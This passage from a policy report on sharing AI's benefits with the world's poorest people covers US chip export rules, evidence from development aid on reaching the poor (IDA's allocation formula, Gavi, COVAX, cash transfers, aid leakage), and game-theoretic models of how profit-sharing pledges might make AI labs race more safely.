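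The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. Compute counts as significant above a limit equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also covers chips that a centre bought for another purpose and later turned over to these customers.

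Besides China, the embargo list includes the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia, South Sudan and Afghanistan, all of them LDCs. Hardly any company in these LDCs could use 760 H100s, so a typical start-up in Kinshasa can still rent a few. But the limit applies to all customers from listed countries combined. If a data centre already rents 755 H100s to a Chinese company, renting ten more to the Kinshasa start-up would exceed the limit. The operator might then turn the start-up away rather than apply for a licence.

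Donating chips directly is harder still, because the rule restores licence requirements for sending them to countries on the embargo list and several others. A charity could still ship chips to a university in Kinshasa, but only with American permission.

The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which are middle-income or rich countries that host or could host regional data centres. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, provided the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

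The same rule formally repeals most of the worldwide chip rule, including its controls on model weights. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce the worldwide rule. American export law now makes it easier to share a model's weights than to share the chips needed to run it.

### Access without control

Some critics of sharing schemes say that access alone leaves a country dependent on its supplier. A ministry that runs its tax system on a foreign cloud can lose the service because of a price rise, a bankruptcy or a diplomatic quarrel. The features that make graded access safer also make such a loss possible.

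This concern leads some people to favour chips and local data centres over cloud credits. But a government that owns its chips still depends on foreign companies for replacements, and the best chips are out of date within a few years. Almost no country could realistically make such chips itself, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them.

Open-weight models give a poorer country a cheaper form of independence. Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, argues that most developing countries cannot control hardware but may be able to control models. He thinks sovereignty for a health ministry means being able to choose a supplier, leave it, and judge the quality of its work. All of these take skilled staff, so he would invest in people first. An LDC with three AI specialists may be unable to judge a supplier even if it owns the model.

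The World Bank similarly argues against trying to build every layer of AI at home. It advises governments to buy models and cloud services from several countries and make sure they can replace any one of them without rebuilding the whole system. Its examples are the national payment networks of India and Brazil, which connect many competing banks and apps. The advice is sensible for a government with several suppliers to choose from, but a small country with an unusual language may have only one.

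Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, want the G7, a group of rich democracies, to set up enforceable guarantees of lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also proposes sharing these across borders, under controls, so that developing countries can catch up. A guarantee would ease much of the worry about sudden withdrawal if the recipient could enforce it. Chad could hardly take an American cloud company to court over a lost service, but the company could pay a deposit in advance that Chad would keep if the service stopped without notice.

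Dependence on a supplier matters less to the poorest when they would otherwise have no service. In a village that has never had a doctor, a diagnostic tool is worth having even if it might disappear in five years. But if a government closes a clinic or stops training nurses because the tool seems good enough, and the supplier then leaves, patients are worse off than before the sharing began. A donor can reduce that risk by paying for the nurses as well.

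## What development aid shows about reaching the poorest

Donors have sent money and medicines to poor countries for decades, and economists have traced where some of it ended up. Like these donors, a fund for sharing AI's gains would have to choose countries and then find the poor people in them.

### Where the poorest people live

In 2023, 44% of people in extreme poverty lived in low-income countries, up from 23% a decade earlier, according to the World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?* The other 56% lived in countries with higher average incomes. If those shares still hold, a fund that paid only low-income countries would miss about 450 million of the 811 million people now living on less than $3 a day.

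Ranking countries by their number of poor people would give a very different list. More than half of all people in extreme poverty live in nine economies, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). A fund could reach most of the poorest people by working in those nine, but it would pass over small countries such as Burundi, where most people are poor.

A rule based on average income can miss large increases in poverty, as Nigeria shows. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that 17.9 million more Nigerians fell into multidimensional poverty between 2021 and 2024, meaning that they lacked several basic necessities at once. This was the largest increase in the world. The increase in Afghanistan, a low-income country, was 5.3 million.

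National averages also hide large differences within countries. The World Bank's *Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty* describes clusters of neighbouring regions where poverty has stayed high for a decade. Nearly three-quarters of the extreme poor live in the countryside. In *Does Foreign Aid Target the Poorest?* (2017), the political scientist Ryan Briggs compared where two multilateral donors located aid projects with household survey data from 17 African countries. He found that, within countries, the projects went disproportionately to regions with more of the richest people.

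Aid directed to the right region can still miss the people who need it. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle studied nutrition surveys from 30 African countries and found that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households, so even a programme that identified the poorest households perfectly would have missed most of these women and children.

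AI may help a little with reaching the poorest. During the pandemic, Togo's government used satellite images and mobile phone records to choose recipients for emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this method wrongly left out 4–21% fewer poor people than choosing whole districts or occupations would have. But people without phones, who are often the poorest, leave no phone records.

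### How the World Bank divides its aid

The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to 78 poorer countries, divides most of its country funding by formula. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) sets out the current version:

a country's share ∝ population × (income per person)^−0.125 × (performance rating)³

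The rating mostly measures how well a country is governed. According to the World Bank's *IDA Country Performance Ratings*, 68% of it is based on public administration (including budgeting and control of corruption), 24% on other economic and social policies, and 8% on the progress of existing World Bank projects.

Income has very little influence in IDA's formula. The formula resembles the one that the seabed authority's finance committee studied, but sets η at only one-eighth. A person in a country with an average income of $700 counts just 20% more than a person in a country averaging $3,000, whereas a utilitarian would count a dollar to the poorer person 4.3 times as much as a dollar to the richer one. IDA gives priority to poor countries mainly by deciding which countries can apply.

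Performance affects how much aid a country receives far more than poverty does. If one country scored 3.5 for performance and another scored 3, the second would have to be about 40 times poorer to receive the same amount per person.

Suppose IDA had $1 billion to divide between two countries of 20 million people each. In the first, average income is $700 and the performance rating is 2.5. In the second, average income is $1,300 and the rating is 4.

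| Rule | Poorer, worse-governed country | Less poor, better-governed country |
|---|---|---|
| IDA's formula in 2009–14, with the rating raised to the fifth power | $93 million | $907 million |
| IDA's formula today, with the rating cubed | $209 million | $791 million |
| Today's formula without the rating | $519 million | $481 million |
| Population and income only, η = 1 | $650 million | $350 million |
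| Population and income only, η = 2 | $775 million | $225 million |

IDA softens this in two ways. Every eligible country gets a base amount of about $20 million a year, which mainly helps small countries. Equal grants from the UN's proposed AI fund would do the same. Some countries in or near conflict also get extra money. A government with an accepted plan to prevent violence can receive 75% more, which would raise the poorer country's $209 million to about $366 million, still less than half of what the other country gets.

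Defenders of performance weighting accept this because they think aid does much more good where policies are sound. The economists Craig Burnside and David Dollar reported in 2000 that aid raised growth in countries with good fiscal, monetary and trade policies, and had little or no effect in others. If that is right, IDA helps more people out of poverty by favouring the better-governed country. Performance weighting also gives governments a reason to improve.

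A prioritarian could agree only if the difference in results is large enough. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, a dollar has to raise incomes in the second country 1.9 times as much as in the first to justify sending it there. With priority at k = 1, the required ratio rises to 3.4.

The evidence for such a large difference is weak. William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman repeated Burnside and Dollar's analysis in 2004 with more years and countries, and the result disappeared. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *An Evaluation of the World Bank Group Strategy for Fragility* found that three-quarters of the Bank's evaluated projects in fragile and conflict-affected countries achieved at least moderately satisfactory results. The rate elsewhere was higher, but less than 1.4 times as high, since no rate can exceed 100%. This comparison somewhat overstates how well projects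 in fragile countries did, because they often set easier goals, such as opening a service rather than improving people's lives.

The evaluation group is reviewing whether the allocation formula directs funds to countries with better ratings and greater needs, but it doesn't plan to fully test whether the formula produces more development for the money. IDA had already reduced the rating's influence by lowering its exponent in the formula from five to four for the 2015–17 financial years and to three from 2018.

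There is also a moral objection that the formula cuts people's aid because of bad government, which they already suffer from. A donor could respond by bypassing the government and sending money through charities or directly to households. The ratings are much less relevant to that kind of aid, since they mostly measure how well a state handles money.

### Gavi's income line and rising co-payments

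The vaccine alliance Gavi uses a simpler test. In 2026 a country can join its programmes if national income is $2,300 per person or less, whether or not the country is well governed. Gavi lists 56 countries as eligible for the programmes, including seven that are already leaving them. The income limit is about twice the World Bank's low-income cut-off, so Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan qualify.

Countries pay part of the cost of their vaccines, and their share rises as they get richer. According to Gavi's *What is co-financing?*, low-income countries usually pay $0.20 a dose. Above the low-income line, a country's contribution rises by 15% a year until it covers 80% of the price. At that rate, a country that starts by paying 10% of a vaccine's price would reach 35% in about nine years. Once a country pays 35% and its average income over three years is above $2,300, it has eight years to take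 over the full cost.

This gradual exit avoids the sudden loss that Bangladesh and Nepal fear when they leave the UN's list of least developed countries, but it doesn't always work. Angola and Timor-Leste both left Gavi's programmes in 2018 and became eligible again in 2026, after Gavi raised its income limit to reduce the risk of countries leaving before they could manage alone.

An income cutoff also excludes poor people in countries above it. When India left Gavi in 2022, about 75 million Indians were still in extreme poverty, by the World Bank's estimate. Gavi could justify this on the grounds that India's government can probably afford vaccines for them. An AI fund could exclude middle-income countries for the same reason, but it would then depend on their governments to look after their own poor.

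### COVAX and the Fair Priority Model

COVAX was the largest recent attempt to share a scarce new technology worldwide. Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. WHO planned to give each participating country doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people. After that, countries facing greater danger would get more.

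Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues objected to the first stage in *An Ethical Framework for Global Vaccine Allocation* (2020). Two countries of the same size can face very different numbers of deaths, so equal doses may do far more good in one than in the other. They proposed the Fair Priority Model, which has three phases:

- Doses go first where they prevent the most years of life lost to early death.
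- Next come countries where vaccines would do most to reduce poverty and economic harm, measured partly by how far people fall below a poverty line.
- Finally, doses go where the virus is spreading fastest, so that ordinary life can resume.

Suppose a batch of vaccine would prevent either 50 deaths in one country, each ten years early, or 20 deaths in another, each forty years early. It would save 500 years of life in the first country and 800 in the second, so the second country would get priority. Emanuel and colleagues count people who die young among the worst off, which resembles Parfit's suggestion that priority might depend on a person's whole life.

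The model would not always have favoured poor countries. In early 2021, recorded death tolls were highest in places like the United States, Brazil and Europe. Chad had a young population and few recorded deaths, so the model might have ranked it low for the first doses and higher in the second phase, when poverty counted. Countries that recorded deaths poorly would also have been at a disadvantage.

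In practice, supply mattered more than either rule. Rich countries had signed contracts directly with manufacturers before COVAX had enough money to do the same. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, and COVAX's first shipment to Africa reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. A month later India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, restricted exports to deal with its own outbreak. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't pass one billion until January 2022. By then fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries.

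Treating all participants alike also meant that rich countries could claim a share. The Associated Press reported that in June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than twice what it sent to all of Africa that month. In October COVAX began directing doses to the countries with the lowest vaccine coverage and the fewest other suppliers.

Some low-income countries couldn't use the doses they did get. The Democratic Republic of Congo gave back about 1.3 million of its first 1.7 million so that other countries could use them before they expired. Doubts about the vaccine and a shortage of money for delivery both contributed. A rule that put the country first would have brought it more doses, but probably wouldn't have led to many more vaccinations.

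COVAX still helped the poorest countries a great deal. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses and, by Gavi's count, supplied 74% of the Covid-19 vaccine that low-income countries received. Without it, they would probably have waited even longer. But most of the help came after the deadliest period, which matters greatly if priority means getting help sooner.

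### What cash does when it arrives

Cash needs no cold storage and doesn't expire, and researchers have studied it unusually closely. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), by Dennis Egger and colleagues, reports the largest experiment. The charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 by mobile phone to each of more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya, a rural county in western Kenya. Households qualified if they had a thatched roof, a rough sign of poverty.

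Egger and colleagues studied how cash transfers affected people who received nothing. They chose at random which of 653 villages would get transfers, giving them to two-thirds of the villages in some areas and one-third in others, and then compared the areas. In the villages that received transfers, the money amounted to over 15% of local output in the peak year.

Recipients spent more on food and durable goods, and much of that money went to local shops and workshops. Households that received nothing also increased their spending by a similar amount, mostly because they earned more. Prices rose by only about 0.1%. Each dollar transferred raised local output by an estimated $2.50, though the margin of error is wide.

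In a 2025 follow-up, Michael Walker and colleagues traced births in the same area and found that the transfers had cut infant deaths by nearly half. The effect was largest when the money arrived around the time of birth and a clinic was nearby, so the cash worked partly because recipients had something useful to spend it on.

If the multiplier of 2.5 is right and the gains go to people about as poor as the recipients, the break-even loss for cash, compared with giving to someone on $3,000, would rise from the 77% calculated earlier to about 91%. That figure is probably too high, because part of the extra output required extra work and money given to the person on $3,000 would also have local effects.

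### How much goes missing

GiveDirectly has generally reported that 80 to 90 cents of each donated dollar reach recipients, with most of the rest covering staff and transfer fees. Its serious failures include a theft it disclosed in 2023, in which some of its staff and others stole about $900,000 from more than 1,700 families in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Aid to governments is harder to follow. In *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (2022), Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers compared World Bank payments to 22 highly aid-dependent countries with bank deposits abroad. When a country received aid, its residents' deposits in places known for bank secrecy rose sharply, while their deposits in other financial centres did not. The increase equalled about 7.5% of the aid. This is a minimum estimate of theft, since officials can also spend stolen money at home.

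Losses at the local level can be much larger. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that Ugandan primary schools received, on average, only 13% of the money the central government sent them between 1991 and 1995. Local officials kept the rest, and schools in poorer communities got less than others. The government then began publishing each transfer in newspapers, and by 2001 schools were receiving more than 80%.

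In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken found that at least 18% of a programme's subsidised rice for poor households had disappeared. That figure, the 7.5% in the offshore study and GiveDirectly's 10–20% are all far below the 77% at which a utilitarian would prefer to give to someone on $3,000. On this evidence, the risk that aid will go missing is usually a reason to choose a better route to the poorest people rather than to help someone richer.

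The Ugandan grants before 1996 are an exception. Their 87% loss is above the utilitarian's limit of 77% but below the prioritarian's limit of 95% at k = 1, so the two would disagree about this real case. By either standard, it would be better to publish the figures in a newspaper.

None of these studies covers the hardest places to reach. Surveyors can't easily track money in a war zone, and losses there may well be higher than in western Kenya. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of people in extreme poverty will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile and conflict-affected countries, or in both.

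### How much donors give, and to whom

The main group of rich donor governments gave about $212 billion in aid in 2024, according to the OECD, which keeps the official count. That was about 7% less than in 2023 after inflation. It equalled 0.33% of their national income, compared with the UN's target of 0.7%. In June 2025 the OECD expected aid to fall a further 9–17% that year, with larger cuts likely for sub-Saharan Africa. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July, and Britain plans to cut its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027.

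Support for IDA, the main fund for the poorest countries, has stalled as well. Donors promised $23.7 billion for its latest three-year round, compared with $23.5 billion for the one before. The Bretton Woods Project's *IDA21 replenishment limps to conclusion with amid wider aid cuts* (2024) reports that African leaders and institutions had called for a total of at least $120 billion, including borrowed money. The total came to $100 billion. The United States later reduced its pledge from $4 billion to $3.2 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *The ABCs of the IFIs*. Poorer countries have made up a little of the difference in health, paying a record $302 million towards Gavi's vaccines for 2025.

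Even the reduced aid total is larger than the roughly $128 billion a year, excluding delivery costs, that might bring everyone up to the $3-a-day poverty line, but most aid has other purposes. Of the $212 billion given in 2024, about $28 billion was spent on refugees living in the donor countries. Direct aid to the least developed countries came to about $35 billion, or around $30 per inhabitant. Ukraine, an upper-middle-income country, received $15.5 billion, or roughly $400 per inhabitant.

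Ukraine urgently needed aid because it was fighting for its survival, and helping it also served the donors' strategic interests. Other patterns of aid are harder to explain by need. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found that colonial ties and voting in the United Nations explained more of the pattern of aid than poverty or good policy did. France favoured its former colonies, and the United States favoured Egypt and Israel. The Nordic countries instead gave more to poor countries that were well governed.

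Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% on average when it takes one of the rotating two-year seats on the UN Security Council, then falls back when it leaves. Poverty in the country does not rise and fall with its term, so the extra money is almost certainly for its vote.

The record of development aid gives little reason to expect a government that controls AI's profits to put the poorest first unless a rule requires it to. Donors do send a good deal of aid to poor countries, though, and money given for strategic reasons can still feed people.

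### From aid to AI revenue

The findings on cash transfers should apply best to sharing AI's benefits. A dollar buys the same food whether it comes from an AI company or a taxpayer, and GiveDirectly's methods would work equally well with either source. A fund that paid households directly would also have little reason to copy IDA's performance rating.

The multiplier would probably be smaller if every village in a country got money at once. Shops in Siaya could buy extra stock from neighbouring areas that had received no transfers. With nationwide transfers, more of the money might go on imports or push up prices.

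A greater share of the money could also be lost when the sums are large. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers found that the share going offshore tended to rise with a country's dependence on aid, and their main sample covered countries where World Bank aid was worth about 2% of national output or more. Dividing $100 billion a year among everyone in low-income countries would provide about $154 per person, or at least 13% of average income in each country. If that money went through governments, 7.5% would be an optimistic estimate of the loss.

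COVAX is a better precedent for computing power than for cash. Chips are scarce, as vaccines were, and a fund that starts raising money after rich buyers have placed their orders will wait behind them. A fund could avoid this by signing purchase contracts early. Open model weights aren't scarce in this way, because a developer in Malawi can copy them without leaving less for anyone else.

AI revenue could be even less steady than aid. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates, a company that owed $100 billion one year would owe about $11 billion the next if its profit fell by 27%, to $1.2 trillion. Clinics and households couldn't plan around such payments, so a fund would have to save much of the money in good years, even though people in extreme poverty need it immediately.

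## Whether promises to share slow the race to build AI

A promise to share AI profits could help poor countries before any money reaches them. Companies and states race to build powerful AI partly because they expect the winner's reward to be enormous. If the winner had to give much of it away, the racers might cut fewer corners on safety, which would lower the risk of a catastrophe for everyone, including a farmer in Malawi. Nobody has tried this on a real AI race, so the evidence comes mostly from mathematical models.

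### Why a leader cuts safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a race between teams that differ in how capable they are at building AI. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, every team suffers a disaster.

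A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the rival, and losing would be worth only 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the rival would do it. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. It reaches that point at 0.4, where the rival could win only by going below 0.2 and would get about 0.2 either way. In general:

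leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

The leader still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader could win with full safety, its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the rival's from 0.2 to 0.5.

Lower enmity makes the race safer. If two teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average disaster risk of about 42% when enmity (e) is 1 and 23% when it is 0.5. With five teams and e still at 0.5, the risk is 45%. Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and e at 0.5, the risk would fall from 23% to zero if neither team knew anyone's capability, including its own, because neither could tell whether it needed to cut corners on safety.

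Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce enmity, including building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, but they don't model any of them.

### Adding a pledge to the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise to give away part of the prize. Let t be the share of the prize that the winner has pledged, and d be how much the companies dislike the recipients. If d is 0, a company values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps. If d is 0.2, the donated dollar is worth 80 cents to it, and if d is 1, it is worth nothing. The results become:

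leader's safety = lead × (1 − td) ÷ ((1 − t) × e), up to a maximum of 1

leader's payoff = (1 − td) × leader's safety

A pledge works because the recipients get their share whichever company wins. The companies then compete only for the rest, so the rival has less to gain by overtaking and the leader can take more precautions.

In the example, a pledge of half the prize to recipients with d at 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.72. The leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 despite giving half the prize away, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. If d is 0.6, the same pledge raises safety only to 0.56. The payoff would then be 0.39, slightly less than without a pledge, so the leader refuses to make one.

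| Share pledged | Dislike of recipients (d) | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 79% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 88% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The leader may refuse a small pledge but accept a larger one. When d is 0.6, it refuses any pledge below about 56%, but a pledge of about 79% would give full safety and a payoff of 0.53. When d is above about 0.71, it refuses every pledge. For a leader that isn't already fully safe, this limit on d is 1 ÷ (1 + its safety without a pledge).

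Modest pledges raise safety only slightly in this model. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example for 2060, the Windfall Clause takes just under 10% of a company's profit. A 10% pledge to recipients with d at 0.2 would raise the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.44.

The timing of a pledge also matters. A company that already knows it has a lead of 0.5 or more in this example is fully safe without a pledge, so signing can only cost it money. Before anyone knows who is ahead, every company has some reason to sign. Bova and colleagues find that, at that stage, two typical competitors with e at 0.5 would pledge the entire prize as long as d was no higher than about 0.4. With five competitors, the limit rises to about 0.67. When d is that high, they would rather see a rival win than give the prize to the recipients, but they sign anyway because the race has become so dangerous. Bova and colleagues sensibly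 advise against making races more dangerous to get signatures.

These results depend on every competitor signing, since the pledge takes effect only when all have signed, and on the winner paying. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a similar problem for governments. Other states might refuse deals they would otherwise want if they expected the United States to be able to break its promises with little penalty.

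### Whether the poorest make good recipients

In the example, the leader signs only if it values a dollar to the recipients at 29 cents or more. A company run purely for its shareholders would probably value a dollar sent to Malawi at close to nothing, so no pledge would attract it. Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away most of their equity, might value it much more. Rich governments spend about a third of one percent of national income on aid, which suggests they value money for foreigners far less than money for their own citizens. It could therefore be harder to win support for a fund that puts the poorest first than for one that helps workers at home.

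But the rival's opinion of the recipients also matters. Bova and colleagues assume that both companies have the same opinion of the recipients. If the companies' opinions can differ, the poorest have a better chance.

Suppose an American company leads a Chinese one by 0.2, with e at 0.5, and each considers pledging half the prize to American workers. The American company values a dollar to those workers at 90 cents, and the Chinese company values it at nothing. The pledge would leave the Chinese company with as much reason to overtake as before, so safety would stay at 0.40 and the American company's payoff would fall to 0.38. If both companies instead pledged the money to people in extreme poverty, and each valued a dollar to those people at 50 cents, safety would rise to 0.60 and the American company's payoff to 0.45. The American company would do better under this second pledge, even though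 it cares less about the recipients, because the Chinese company cares about them too.

Rivals in the race to build AI might agree most easily to share benefits with people in Malawi or Chad, who threaten neither side. This is a strategic reason to put them first, but it holds only if both sides place some real value on helping them.

### What a smaller prize does to three AI labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies speed instead of precautions. In its model, three identical labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but its speed adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share.

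The key quantity is the prize share, the part of the labs' combined final value that only the winner gets. Each lab receives an equal part of the rest if there is no catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, the sum of the risks over time, by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning (7.5%), and π is the prize share. With three labs and a prize share of 0.50, the labs slow down only if a month's delay reduces the hazard by about 8.3%. If the prize share is 0.25, a reduction of 4.5% is enough.

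| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize share 0.75 | 95%, the maximum | About 15 months | 81.4% |
| Prize share 0.50 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize share 0.25 | 8.4% | About 29 months | 48.7% |
| One rule on research for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan changes the prize share directly and doesn't model a pledge or its recipients, so applying this result to profit-sharing is an inference. In the baseline, the prize is three times as large as what each lab gets regardless of who wins. Halving the prize share from 0.50 to 0.25 would therefore mean giving away two-thirds of the prize while leaving the rest of the labs' value unchanged.

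A flat levy on all AI profits would take the same fraction of the prize as of other profits, so the prize share would stay at 0.50. The labs would race as fast as before unless they cared about what the levy paid for. A pledge with rising brackets, such as the Windfall Clause, is better suited to slowing a race because it takes a larger fraction of a winner's enormous profits.

The possible gain for poor people is large. If a catastrophe would cost someone on $700 a year about $7,000, as assumed earlier, a 26-point fall in risk would be worth about $1,840 to that person. A slower race also delays AI's benefits. If AI would eventually raise that person's income by 10%, a delay of 11 months would cost them about $64. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would make up for that.

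Gan's numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rests on that group's judgement. Gan also chose the value of κ so that the labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model can't test whether competition for a prize is what drives real labs, because Gan assumes a racing speed and attributes to the prize whatever the other forces don't explain.

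Competition for the prize matters less in Gan's model if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, it explains an average of 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65%. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%, which is below that level. The model leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race and keeps each lab's spending on safety research fixed.

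Other models show an effect in the same direction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When winning brings a smaller advantage, the states don't have to consider a catastrophe quite as bad for a joint pause to be stable. In some cases both states would prefer a joint pause but still race, because each fears that the other will. A smaller advantage would not remove that distrust by itself.

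*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. Sharing profits would reduce what the winner gains, but it would not change how much a small lead improves those odds.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

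In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because a lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits could still reduce risk by making labs devote more compute to safety research. But if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra compute from their customers. The risk of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the labs also followed a common rule on capability research.

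The terms Gan describes don't require the winner to share its profits, so the companies have as much to win as before they signed. A binding pledge could change that, but probably only if all of them joined. Gan calculates that if only one company slowed to the pace set by a common rule, the other two would reduce capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would bring.

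### Sharing technology with a rival

Giving technology to a rival can make the rival less hostile, but it is risky because it can also shrink the leader's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, if sharing halves the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, it must also halve hostility (e) from 0.5 to 0.25 just to keep the leader's safety at 0.40.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. At each stage they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. If the state that is behind has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits. Once it catches up, it has a real chance of winning and starts taking risks. Sharing technology with such a state can therefore draw it into the race.

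The result reverses when the states are bitter enemies and the lagging state is fairly capable. The lagging state then gambles on an unsafe version of the AI because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls.

In a simplified case with a single gamble, suppose a state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 2% chance of winning. Gambling is worthwhile only if losing is at least 85% as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is 20% instead, gambling is worthwhile once losing is 35% as bad. Technology that raised the state's chance of winning from 2% to 20% would therefore make it much more willing to take the risk.

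Even shared safety research can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* includes cases in which states hold back their riskiest technology because it is too dangerous, until a partial safety improvement leads them to use it. The overall risk can then rise. If states would deploy the technology anyway, safety improvements reduce the risk. A small improvement may therefore do less good than it appears to, though this doesn't mean companies should hide safety research.

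Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives another reason for caution. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind another and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader paused, the follower would catch up in 12 months, or in only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. With equal compute, the leader would have much less time to respond if the follower broke an agreement to pause, and deterring a secret breakout would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Giving chips to a rival could therefore undermine the agreement they were meant to secure.

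In Gan's model of three labs, if every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all three would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader can also share technology on the condition that its rival stops pursuing the most dangerous kind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, examines such a bargain between two states. Whenever the leader makes an ordinary AI discovery, it passes an older one to the follower, which does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

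Sometimes the bargain works only when the follower is a moderate distance behind. In one example, a follower one discovery behind prefers to race. If it is two behind, both sides keep the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because the follower no longer threatens it. A country like Chad is so far behind that it would get nothing from such a bargain.

Paying the follower in cash can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays the follower to do nothing, the gap between them grows until the follower can't realistically return to the race, and the leader no longer has a reason to pay. The follower can foresee this, so it may refuse the money from the start. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager also find cases where only cash works.

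### What companies and governments have actually done

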